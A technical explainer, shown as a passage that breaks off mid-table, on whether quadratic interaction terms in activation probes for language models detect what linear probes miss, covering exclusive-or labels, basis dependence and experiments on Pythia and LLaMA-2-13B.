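# Interaction terms in activation probes: do they find what linear probes miss?

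## Linear probes, quadratic probes and what separates them

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. Researchers train probes to find out what information a network holds at some point in its computation. Developers also use them as monitors, for example to flag a harmful request before a chatbot replies. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. A quadratic probe also adds weighted products of two activations, called interaction terms, so the effect of one activation can depend on the value of another. Interaction terms add a great many coefficients, and it is far from clear that they find anything a linear probe misses.

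### How researchers train a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector and written z. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, this vector has 5,376 numbers. Papers on probing tend to call each number a neuron, even when the vector comes from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes, such as the language of a text. A single feature can be spread across thousands of neurons, using a small part of each.

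*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how to train a probe. The researcher takes a model that has finished training on its own task and keeps its weights fixed. They then run a second dataset, labelled for the property of interest, through the model and store the activation vectors from one layer. A classifier is trained to predict the label from the vector, with some examples kept back for testing. For instance, *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts labelled harmful or harmless and averages the activation vectors over all the tokens of each prompt. It then fits a score, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability of harm. A score of 0 becomes 50 percent, a positive score more, and a negative score less.

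Training a probe does not change the model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, kept the training signal of their probes from reaching the network, and compared the probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once.

### Why the default is linear

Alain and Bengio observed that no layer of a network can add information about the input, yet deeper layers make the right answer easier to predict. They compared a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump holds more information, but only the photograph lets a human react in time. They used linear separability to measure how usable the information has become, because the last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum,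 and running the probe takes one multiplication per neuron on activations the model has already computed.

Later arguments for linear probes rely more on their weakness. If an activation vector preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task from it, so its success is evidence about the classifier rather than the vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem on ELMo, a 2018 language model. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so a probe could do well only by memorising the tags. On real tags, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy and a small neural network 97.3. On random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2 percent and the network 92.8. Because the network was only 0.1 points better on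 real tags but much better at memorising random ones, its small advantage is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly.

The linear probe still scored 71.2 percent on random tags, and the network's nonlinearity was not the only reason it scored higher. When Hewitt and Liang cut the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on random tags fell from 92.8 to 80.6 percent, while its accuracy on real tags fell only from 97.3 to 97.2 percent. The number of coefficients matters as well as the kind of function, which is one reason to count them carefully for interaction terms.

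Belinkov reports that Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most complex probe available when estimating how much information a representation holds about a property. Most researchers use simpler probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) repeats the worry that a nonlinear probe may solve the task on its own, and adds that nonlinear probes raised accuracy across the models tested without changing the conclusions. Linear probes are also the usual baseline for monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes one that averages its scores over tokens, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists variants that take the highest score, the last token's score or the highest rolling average.

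### The quadratic score and its price

The linear score is a bias plus a weighted sum:

s = w₀ + w·z

The quadratic score adds a square table of weights W, with one entry for every ordered pair of neurons:

s = w₀ + w·z + zᵀWz

Written out, zᵀWz is the sum of W_ij z_i z_j over all i and j, including each neuron multiplied by itself.

For a vector of two neurons, z = (2, 3), a linear probe with a bias of −1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2 gives a score of −1 + 0.5·2 − 0.2·3 = −0.6, or a probability of about 0.35. If W has 0.1 and −0.1 on its diagonal and 0.2 in both off-diagonal entries, the quadratic term adds 0.1·2² + (0.2 + 0.2)·2·3 − 0.1·3² = 1.9, which raises the score to 1.3 and the probability to about 0.79. Raising the first neuron from 2 to 3 increases the linear score by 0.5, whatever the value of the second neuron. The same change increases the quadratic score by 2.2 if the second neuron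 is 3 but decreases it by 0.2 if the second neuron is −3, a dependence that no choice of linear weights can produce.

A linear probe on Gemma's 5,376 neurons has 5,377 coefficients, one for each neuron plus the bias. A quadratic probe adds one for each neuron's square and one for each pair of neurons. Since z₁z₂ and z₂z₁ are the same product, each pair counts once, which makes 5,376 × 5,377 / 2 = 14,453,376 more coefficients. Products of three neurons would add roughly 26 billion. Few labelled datasets for probing have anywhere near 14 million examples, and a probe with more coefficients than examples can easily overfit by fitting accidents of its training data.

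Low-rank probes keep the products and give up most of the freedom in their weights. Oldfield and colleagues replace zᵀWz with

Σ_r λ_r (u_r·z)²

where r runs from 1 to a chosen rank R. Each u_r is a learned direction, a list of 5,376 weights. The probe takes the weighted sum of the neurons along that direction, squares it, multiplies it by a learned number λ_r and adds up the results. At rank 64 this takes 64 × 5,376 weights for the directions and 64 for the λs, 344,128 in all. That is about 2.4 percent of the full table, though still 64 times the size of the linear probe. Every pair of neurons still receives a weight, because multiplying out the squares gives z_i z_j the coefficient 2Σ_r λ_r u_ir u_jr. But the probe can no longer set the weight of one pair without disturbing others.

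Even a bare product of two neurons fits this form, as

z₁z₂ = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)²

which for z = (2, 3) is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. It takes two directions, and their λs must have opposite signs. The "bilinear probe" that Oldfield and colleagues use as a comparison has no λs and can only add squares, so it cannot represent this product. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, let each term multiply two different directions, (v·z)(v′·z), and under that definition z₁z₂ has rank one. A rank in one paper is therefore not the same allowance as an equal rank in the other.

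An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron, the plainest type of neural network) is similar to the low-rank probe. With one hidden layer, it also takes weighted sums of the neurons along learned directions, but it sets negative sums to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas the low-rank probe squares every sum. It then adds up the results using a second set of weights. With 64 hidden units and no biases, it has exactly 344,128 coefficients, so the two probes can be compared at equal size. A wider MLP probe can approximate more complicated functions, while a quadratic probe remains a polynomial of degree two at any rank. An MLP probe also has no coefficient for a given pair of neurons, so nobody can look up what the pair contributed.

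A linear probe gives the same score whether one averages the activation vectors over a text first or averages the per-token scores afterwards, but a quadratic probe can give different scores. Suppose a text has two tokens with vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4). The product of the two neurons' activations is zero at each token, but the averaged vector is (2, 2), which gives a product of 4. Oldfield and colleagues average first, so an interaction term in their probes can respond to two neurons that were active only at opposite ends of a prompt.

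### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers also prefer linear probes because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. On this view, the more strongly a feature is present, the further the activation vector extends along that feature's direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues with making the phrase popular, and counts 447 new papers using it in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. A strong version of the hypothesis covers all features, so one counterexample refutes it. A weak version covers only some features and is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Many of the papers in the survey assume the hypothesis without testing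 it, and use it to justify linear tools.

Lee and colleagues propose a narrower statement that an experiment can contradict. They define a feature as linearly represented at a given layer of a given model, for a given set of inputs, if some linear function of the activations (in effect, a linear probe) predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance. Meeting this definition doesn't imply that the feature is linearly represented at other layers or in other models.

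Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence against the strong version in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They looked for features that need two or more dimensions and can't be broken down into simpler parts, whether those parts are independent (like latitude and longitude) or never occur together (like dog breeds). In the small language model GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months around another. They then intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models used them for arithmetic that wraps around, such as counting forward from a weekday.

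A linear probe can read weekdays even when they are arranged around a circle. A straight line can separate any one of the seven points, or any run of neighbours, from the rest, so the probe can detect "Saturday" or "weekend". Engels and colleagues note that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Within the plane of the circle, a linear probe fails on labels that alternate from point to point. Separating odd from even months there takes a polynomial of degree six, because it must change sign twelve times around the circle, so a quadratic probe would fail too. Lee and Kondor tested synthetic labels of this kind from degree two to degree eight, and in every case a probe one degree short stayed at chance. The simplest case, four points with alternating labels, is the exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two properties holds. In real activation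 vectors, months also differ along many directions outside the circle, and a linear probe can use those.

Researchers disagree about how much the circles count against one-dimensional features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such circles can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) recovers curved structures from single-direction features whose activity is correlated. A linear probe's success also doesn't identify the direction along which the model stores a feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example in which the stored directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, so a probe for "cat" works best along a different direction, at right angles to "happy".

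### Better detection and evidence about the model

If a quadratic probe beats a linear one on held-out examples, that may be enough for a developer who wants a monitor, provided the examples resemble the inputs the monitor will receive in use. But it reveals little about what the model represents, because a difference in accuracy alone is consistent with three explanations. The model may encode two features, each along its own direction, while the label depends on their product. The probe then computes the product, and the model may never combine the features. Alternatively, the model may represent the property in a form that no linear function can read. Or the larger probe may have learned regularities in the dataset that have little to do with the property.

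Even when a linear probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe reads. Belinkov describes experiments in which a probe could learn to predict a property, although that property had the same value throughout the model's training data and so could not help with the model's task. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and only an intervention like the one on the weekday circles can test whether the model uses it.

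Even for detection, results depend on the metric. Lee and Kondor mostly report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Oldfield and colleagues report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positives that the probe flags). Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. For the same probe, the F1 score is 0.5 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.8 with a threshold of 0.3. A gain in F1 can therefore come partly from where the threshold falls, and F1 scores are not comparable with AUROC scores.

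### Products of neurons and interactions of features

An interaction term multiplies neurons, so it doesn't necessarily represent an interaction between features. Suppose the model uses the two-neuron vector to encode one feature as a = z₁ + z₂ and another as b = z₁ − z₂. The interaction of the features is ab = z₁² − z₂², which contains no product of different neurons. The product of the neurons, z₁z₂, equals (a² − b²)/4, so it has no ab term. Which products appear depends on the coordinates used to describe the activations.

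Lee and Kondor turn this into a rule for designing probes. They prove that two models with identical outputs have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift, and argue that a probe converted from one set of coordinates to the other should still belong to the same family. Low-rank probes meet this requirement because the conversion changes their directions but keeps their rank within its bound, while probes restricted to a short list of neuron products don't. On synthetic data with 64 dimensions, a full quadratic probe converted to new coordinates reproduced its scores almost exactly, but a probe restricted to the same 50 products as before fell to an R² of −18.3, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The proof covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the layers in between, where researchers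 often place their probes, may have different symmetries. The two-neuron example doesn't depend on this proof and holds at any layer.

Neuron pairs from a real monitor are hard to interpret. Oldfield and colleagues gave Gemma a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb, and their probe, cut off after the quadratic term, returned a score of 18.11, which is clearly harmful. The pairs they single out as raising the score most, neuron 4830 with neuron 2483 and neuron 4830 with neuron 4916, each added 0.005. The attribution is exact, but Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations are dense and have no obvious meaning to a human reader. To show that two features interact, a researcher has to first find each feature's direction and then multiply the scores along those directions.

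## Exclusive-or labels, which no linear probe can fit

The exclusive or is the simplest label that depends on how two features combine. Two features, a and b, each equal +1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent. For a set of news articles, a could mean "written in French" and b could mean "about sport". The exclusive or is true for French articles that are not about sport and for sports articles that are not in French. If all four combinations are equally common, knowing only one feature does not help predict the label.

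### Four corners and one product

The four combinations of a and b are the corners of a square, and a linear score on them has the form

s(a, b) = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b

Adding the scores of opposite corners cancels both weights:

s(1, 1) + s(−1, −1) = 2w₀

s(1, −1) + s(−1, 1) = 2w₀

To fit the exclusive or, a linear probe must give negative scores to both corners where a and b are the same and positive scores to both corners where they differ. The first two scores would then have a negative sum and the other two a positive sum. But a linear probe's two sums are always equal, so no choice of weights works. Adding a single interaction term solves the task, because −ab is +1 when a and b differ and −1 when they are the same.

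Extra neurons don't help a linear probe if the model simply adds the two features together. Suppose the activation vector is

z = c + a·p + b·q

where p and q are the features' directions and c is constant. Any weighted sum of the neurons is again a constant plus a multiple of a plus a multiple of b, so the proof holds for 5,376 neurons as well as for two. It breaks down if the vector also contains a term ab·r, because a linear probe can then read the label along r. Researchers have found exclusive-or directions of this kind in language models, so whether a linear probe fails depends on the activations as well as on the label.

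No linear probe can fit all four corners, but one can get three right. The score 1 + a + b is positive everywhere except at (−1, −1), so its only error is at (1, 1). If the corners are equally common, its accuracy is 75 percent. Trained linear probes still tend to reach only 50 percent, for a reason that also applies to many other labels.

### Classes with the same average

In the square, the "same" corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to (0, 0), and so do the "different" corners. Researchers usually fit linear probes by logistic regression, which minimises a convex loss. For a convex loss, the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. So if both classes have the same mean μ, giving every input the constant score w₀ + w·μ yields an expected loss at least as low as the original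 probe's. Training therefore pushes the weights towards zero, and any small weights that remain come from chance variation in the sample.

*LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing a concept from a model's activations, calls this situation linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor under any convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a yes-or-no concept is linearly guarded if and only if the two class means are equal. Classes with equal means can still differ in other ways, so a quadratic probe may still detect a concept after an eraser has ensured that no linear probe can.

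The two exclusive-or classes differ in the covariance of neurons a and b, which measures how they vary together. Each neuron has a variance of 1 in both classes, but their covariance is +1 in the "same" class and −1 in the "different" class. The squares a² and b² are always 1, so only the product ab distinguishes the classes.

For classes that follow normal distributions, one can work out the best possible probe exactly. Let class 1 have mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁, and class 0 have mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀. Up to a constant, the log density of class k at the point z is

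−½(z − μ_k)ᵀΣ_k⁻¹(z − μ_k) − ½ log det Σ_k

By Bayes' rule, the log odds of class 1 are the difference between the two log densities plus the log of the ratio of the class frequencies. Multiplying out the brackets gives a quadratic score, w₀ + w·z + zᵀWz, with

W = ½(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)

w = Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀

and all the remaining terms in the bias w₀. The boundary between the classes is the set of points where the score is zero. If the covariances are equal, W vanishes and the best probe is linear. If both means are zero, w vanishes and only squares and products remain.

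For example, suppose two neurons have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, with a correlation of 0.6 in class 0 and −0.6 in class 1. If the classes are equally common, the formula reduces to a score of −1.875·z₁z₂. At z = (1, −1) the score is 1.875, which corresponds to a probability of about 87 percent for class 1. Because the classes overlap, even this ideal probe classifies only about 70 percent of examples correctly. Every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because its distribution is symmetric around zero in both classes.

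### Synthetic tests of the required degree

Lee and Kondor tested the exclusive or by embedding a and b in 64 dimensions with a random linear map and a shift. They trained on 5,000 examples, tested on 2,000 and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives. The linear probe scored 0.501 and the full quadratic probe 1.000. The algebra already establishes what each probe can represent, but the experiment also showed that 5,000 examples were enough to fit the quadratic probe's 2,145 coefficients.

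Their circular N-parity tests place 2N evenly spaced points around a circle and alternate the labels, so N = 2 is the exclusive or. A polynomial probe of degree N reached an accuracy of 0.985 to 0.995 on 200 held-out points, while one of degree N − 1 stayed at chance. More data would not have helped the lower-degree probe, because it could not fit even the 2N training points.

The argument about the corners of the square also explains this result. On a circle, a polynomial of degree d is a sum of waves with at most d cycles each. Any wave with fewer than N cycles has the same total over the positive points as over the negative ones. A probe of degree N − 1 therefore gives the two groups equal totals, so its scores cannot be all positive in one group and all negative in the other. A wave with exactly N cycles can peak at every positive point and reach its lowest value at every negative one.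 For six points, this wave is the cubic 4x³ − 3x, where x is the horizontal coordinate.

### Boolean tasks on Pythia

Lee and Kondor then tested the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of small open language models from EleutherAI. They gave the models sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." and trained three linear probes on the last token's activations, one for each statement. All three probes had an AUROC of 1.000 at every layer tested. Lee and Kondor then fitted polynomials of increasing degree to the three probe scores and recorded, for each of five tasks, the lowest degree that reached an AUROC of 0.99.

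| Label | Lowest sufficient degree |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A and B and C | 1 |
| At least two of A, B and C | 1 |
| Exactly one of A and B | 2 |
| An odd number of A, B and C | 3 |

The degrees were the same at every layer tested in both models, so Lee and Kondor conclude that the required degree depends on the task and not the layer. However, the polynomials received only the three probe scores, and three accurate scores would give the same table whichever model they came from. The experiment leaves open whether a linear probe on Pythia's full activation vector could read the exclusive-or along a separate direction.

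On the last task, linear scores had AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.48 and quadratic scores reached up to 0.68, although in theory neither separates the classes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that this can happen because equal class means rule out a lower convex loss, but AUROC measures only the order of the scores. Suppose a, b and c are each 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Their sum takes the values 3, −1, −1 and −1 when an odd number of statements is true, and −3, 1, 1 and 1 otherwise. Both classes average zero, but only 7 of the 16 positive–negative pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of about 0.44, or 0.56 with the sign reversed. AUROC can therefore differ slightly from 0.5 even when the class means are equal.

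The table also shows that a label can involve a product and still suit a linear probe. "A and B" equals (1 + a)(1 + b)/4, which contains ab, but the linear score a + b − 1 has the right sign at all four corners. Another of their experiments makes the same point with continuous numbers. They drew the width and height of a rectangle uniformly between 0 and 1, embedded them in 64 dimensions with some noise, and asked probes to predict the area. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.853 and a full quadratic probe 1.000. Most of the variation in the area is linear because width and height vary around ½ instead of zero:

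wh = −¼ + ½w + ½h + (w − ½)(h − ½)

Without noise, the linear part accounts for 6/7 of the variance (about 0.857), and only the last term needs an interaction. Exclusive-or is the extreme case, in which both features are balanced around zero and the linear part disappears.

For some features, adding interaction terms does not improve on a linear probe. In classifying words as singular or plural, a linear probe on the 512 raw activations of Pythia-70m had a balanced accuracy of 0.919, and a full quadratic probe had 0.917. The quadratic probe took 44 minutes to train, while the linear one took 38 seconds.

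### Why polynomials and not some other curve

Products are only one way to make a probe nonlinear. Lee and Kondor argue for them because they think a change of coordinates should not take a probe out of its family. A family is closed under affine changes if this holds for every invertible linear map plus a shift.

Their theorem concerns finite-dimensional families, in which every score is a weighted sum of the same finite list of continuous functions. If such a family is closed under all affine changes, it consists of either the zero function alone or all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes with a bias are the degree-one family and full quadratic probes are the degree-two family, so no closed family lies between them.

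The proof uses shifts, stretches and mixtures of the coordinates in turn:

- The difference between a function and a slightly shifted copy approaches the function's derivative, so a family closed under shifts also contains derivatives. In finite dimensions, this leaves only polynomials, exponentials (which include sine waves) and their products.
- Stretching the coordinates turns eᶻ into e²ᶻ, e³ᶻ and so on, and no finite list of functions can generate them all. Only polynomials remain.
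- Replacing z₁ with z₁ + z₂ turns z₁² into z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂². Repeated changes of this sort produce every product of the highest degree, and taking derivatives then supplies all the lower degrees.

Mathematicians had already proved closely related results. Almira (2016), in *On Loewner's characterization of polynomials*, gives a new proof of a 1959 theorem that in two or more dimensions, any finite-dimensional family of functions closed under shifts, rotations and reflections contains only polynomials. This fails in one dimension, where the family built from 2ˣ and 2⁻ˣ is closed under shifts and reflections. Almira and Hu (2025), in *Characterization of polynomials by their invariance properties*, extend the result to other groups of transformations. Lee and Kondor cite Almira and Hu's paper as a precedent and claim only the connection to probing as new.

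The theorem excludes MLP probes only because it requires a finite-dimensional family. An MLP probe with biases is also closed under affine changes, because its first layer can absorb the matrix and the shift. But the sum of two networks with 64 hidden units generally needs 128, so MLP probes of a fixed size do not form a finite-dimensional family in the required sense. Low-rank quadratic probes fail the same requirement, since adding two probes of rank one can give rank two. Lee and Kondor justify low-rank probes by a separate proof that linear changes of coordinates preserve rank. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer a low-rank probe to an MLP probe.

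### Where the symmetry holds

The argument for affine changes is based on the last layer, where a language model computes a score for each possible next token as a weighted sum of the final activations. Suppose two models give identical scores on every input. Lee and Kondor assume that the final activations span all d dimensions and that each model's matrix of output weights has rank d. Then some d tokens have linearly independent weights, and their scores determine the activation vector through d linear equations. Since the two models' scores agree, one model's activations must be a fixed invertible matrix times the other's. The shift in an affine change is needed only if the output scores have biases. Without biases, a family of squares and products with no linear terms would also be closed under these changes.

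Real models rarely have identical outputs, but Lee and Kondor also cover models that agree approximately. They show that after the best linear conversion, the mismatch between the models' activations is at most ε/σ₀. Here ε is the root-mean-square difference in output scores, and σ₀ is the smallest singular value of one model's output matrix, which measures how much the output depends on the direction that affects it least. If σ₀ is 0.01, a difference of 0.1 in the scores allows a mismatch of up to 10 in the activations. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the activations match along directions that barely affect the output.

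A narrower symmetry, rotation, is known to be exact in the middle of a network. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, shows that one can rotate the residual stream without changing the output. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that this requires multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by the rotation and every matrix that reads from it by the rotation's inverse. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the rotation cancels before it reaches a block's nonlinear function.

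The argument works for models that use RMSNorm, because RMSNorm divides the activation vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotations don't change. It requires first multiplying any learned scale factors into the next matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the neurons, which singles out one direction, so *SliceGPT* first converts models that use LayerNorm to RMSNorm.

Closure under rotations alone doesn't require probes to be polynomials. The length of the activation vector is not a polynomial, but rotations don't change it, so its multiples form a one-dimensional family that is closed under rotations. Lee and Kondor's theorem is therefore a reason to try polynomials on the residual stream, but it doesn't rule out the alternatives there.

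### Interacting neurons depend on the basis

The freedom to rotate has a direct consequence for claims about pairs of neurons. Turn the axes of a two-neuron vector by 45 degrees, so that

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Then z₁z₂ = (u² − v²)/2. This identity lets a low-rank probe build a product from two squares. In the new coordinates, the "same" corners of the exclusive or lie on the u axis and the "different" corners lie on the v axis. The label is true when v² exceeds u², so the probe needs no product of different neurons.

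Something similar is true of every quadratic probe. For any symmetric table of weights W, some rotation makes W diagonal, leaving only squares. If the probe reads the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, we can build this rotation into the model's weights. This gives a second model with the same outputs and an equivalent probe with the same scores, but no interactions between neurons. A large weight on the pair z₁z₂ therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the number of squares needed and the signs of their weights, and a rotation also preserves the sizes of those weights.

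The objection applies to pairs in the residual stream, but not to pairs of neurons inside a block. The nonlinear function acts on each of those neurons separately, so rotating them would generally change the output.

The same dependence on the basis explains why Lee and Kondor's sparse probe, which used 50 fixed products, failed after a change of coordinates while the full quadratic probe still worked. Their target was the product of two linear scores, plus a third linear score and noise, and they chose the 50 products most correlated with that target. They applied 20 random affine changes of coordinates without retraining. Each time, they converted the full probe's coefficients but restricted the sparse probe to its original 50 positions in the table of weights.

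The restriction caused the collapse. Converting all of the sparse probe's coefficients would also have preserved its scores, but the converted probe would generally have needed many more than 50 terms. So the experiment doesn't show that sparse probes detect poorly in the coordinates they were trained in. In the rectangle experiment, a sparse probe's average R² was 0.915 in its own coordinates and fell below zero when the probe was moved to equivalent ones, while a low-rank probe's stayed at 0.991.

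Retraining in each new basis reduces the problem but does not remove it. Lee and Kondor took 29 coordinates derived from linear probes on Pythia-70m, changed the basis 20 times and refitted each type of probe on five interaction tasks. The AUROC varied across bases with a standard deviation of 0.0011 for a rank-one probe and 0.0040 for a full quadratic probe. An MLP probe of matched size had a standard deviation of 0.1883 and a mean AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.985 for both polynomial probes. Each type of probe can represent the same functions in every basis, so the differences across bases come from training, including the penalty on large weights, which depends on the coordinates.

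## Language models that store exclusive-or combinations as directions

A linear probe can fit the exclusive or of two features only if the activation vector contains a term ab·r in addition to a·p and b·q. In January 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks found such a term for two unrelated features in LLaMA-2-13B, although he had set out to show that language models have none.

### Marks's experiments on LLaMA-2-13B

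The dispute began with a Google DeepMind paper on contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without using labels. When the researchers added an irrelevant word such as "banana" or "shed" to the prompts, the method could instead find the exclusive or of that word and the property it was meant to find. Marks doubted that a model would contain such a combination. Rohin Shah, who had worked on the paper, replied that a model that linearly represents two features may also linearly represent their exclusive or, even if it has no obvious use for it. Shah claimed this only for the case in the paper and guessed that it was common elsewhere. Marks tested the stronger claim that this holds for any two linearly represented features.

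Marks used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated ones, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement had three binary features: the speaker, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks took the 5,120 residual-stream activations at layer 14 for the final full stop and trained linear probes on 2,400 of the statements by logistic regression. On the other 600, the probes for exclusive-or labels had perfect or near-perfect accuracy. Marks got the same result after moving the names to the end, and again with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

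The exclusive or of speaker and negation is better evidence for Shah's claim than the exclusive or of negation and truth. The exclusive or of negation and truth corresponds to whether the city is in the country named. For example, "The city of Turin is not in Italy" is negated and false, "The city of Calgary is in Canada" is neither, and in both cases the city is in that country. A model would probably look up that fact anyway to judge the statement. The exclusive or of speaker and negation has no such plain meaning, since it groups Alice's plain statements with Bob's negated ones.

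Marks also subtracted the average activation vector of each group, negated and plain, from the activations of the statements in that group. This gives the two groups equal means, so a linear probe can no longer detect negation, but probes for the exclusive or of speaker and negation still worked. This matches the algebra, where a is speaker and b is negation. The subtraction removes b·q, which is constant within each group, but leaves ab·r, which averages zero within each group when the two speakers are equally common.

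The baseline is 75 percent, the accuracy of a linear score that gets three of the four corners right. To test whether architecture alone could produce the result, Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B within each parameter, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall statistics of its weights. Probes could still detect the speaker and the negation, because "Alice" and "not" still had fixed embeddings. The probe for the exclusive or of the two did not beat 75 percent. This doesn't rule out a weak ab·r term in the shuffled network, since an accuracy between 50 and 75 percent is possible with or without that term.

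Others had less success. One researcher put one of the two names in front of each Amazon review and probed a different model. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment each passed 90 percent accuracy, but a probe for their exclusive or reached at most 75 percent, a result the researcher reported with low confidence. Another group tried Pythia-70m and beat 75 percent only at the last layer of one training checkpoint. Marks's statements were short and nearly identical in form, which may have made the combinations easier for a probe to detect than in ordinary text.

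### What is left for a quadratic probe

A quadratic probe gains little over a linear probe when the model has already stored the product. The quadratic probe can multiply the scores along p and q, but a linear probe can read the same number along r with far fewer coefficients. If the two probes perform equally well on a label that involves a product, that therefore doesn't show that the model treats the features separately, because it may have multiplied them in an earlier layer.

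If the activation vector already contains pairwise products such as ab, a quadratic probe can also compute exclusive ors of three or four features. It multiplies ab by a third feature c for the three-way case and by cd for the four-way case. Lee and Kondor's result that three-way parity needs degree three applies to polynomials in the three features' scores alone.

The model doesn't have to store the exclusive or itself. Let AND be 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Then

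ab = 4·AND − 1 − a − b

so a linear probe that can read a, b and AND as numbers can also read the exclusive or. OR would do as well, because every yes-or-no function of two features is a weighted sum of 1, a, b and ab. Any such function with an ab term supplies the missing piece.

A linear probe can classify "A and B" without any product because classification requires only weak linear representation. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from ε-linear representation. A feature is weakly linearly represented if some linear score is higher on every positive example than on every negative one. It is ε-linearly represented if some linear score stays within ε of 1 on every positive and within ε of 0 on every negative. The score a + b − 1 separates "A and B" from the rest, but its values are 1, −1, −1 and −3, so it represents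 the feature only weakly. To compute the exclusive or, the probe needs a score for "A and B" that is about equal on all three negative combinations, and the model can produce one only with a nonlinear step.

### How one layer computes many ANDs

A single neuron can compute an AND. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which replaces negative sums with zero, outputs 1 only when both are 1. Computing the AND of every pair of 100 features this way would take 4,950 neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that far fewer are enough when only a few features are present at a time. They call this computation in superposition, by analogy with superposition in storage, where a model stores more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions.

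In this construction, each neuron adds up a small random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active only when at least two features in its subset are present. A linear probe reads the AND of two features by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both. Suppose there are 20 such neurons. If both features are present, each neuron outputs at least 1. If only one is present, most output 0, but a neuron whose subset contains another active feature outputs 1. If two of the 20 neurons do this, the average is 0.1 instead of 0. Such errors shrink as the layer gets wider. For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, the width has to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the total number of features.

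Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases ε-linearly represents every pairwise AND, so the weights don't have to be designed. For a given pair of features, the probe sorts the neurons into those that the two features push in the same direction and those they push in opposite directions. If only one feature is present, both groups have the same average output. If both are present, the pushes add up in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the difference between the groups' average outputs indicates the AND.

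These theorems show what a layer can do. To see what training produces, Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 neurons to compute all the pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, three of them active at a time. In the trained layer every neuron contributed to every output. Each neuron gave each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, with no visible pattern. For any two inputs this makes four kinds of neuron: A has the positive weight on both, B1 on the first only, B2 on the second only, and C on neither. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are:

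| First input | Second input | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
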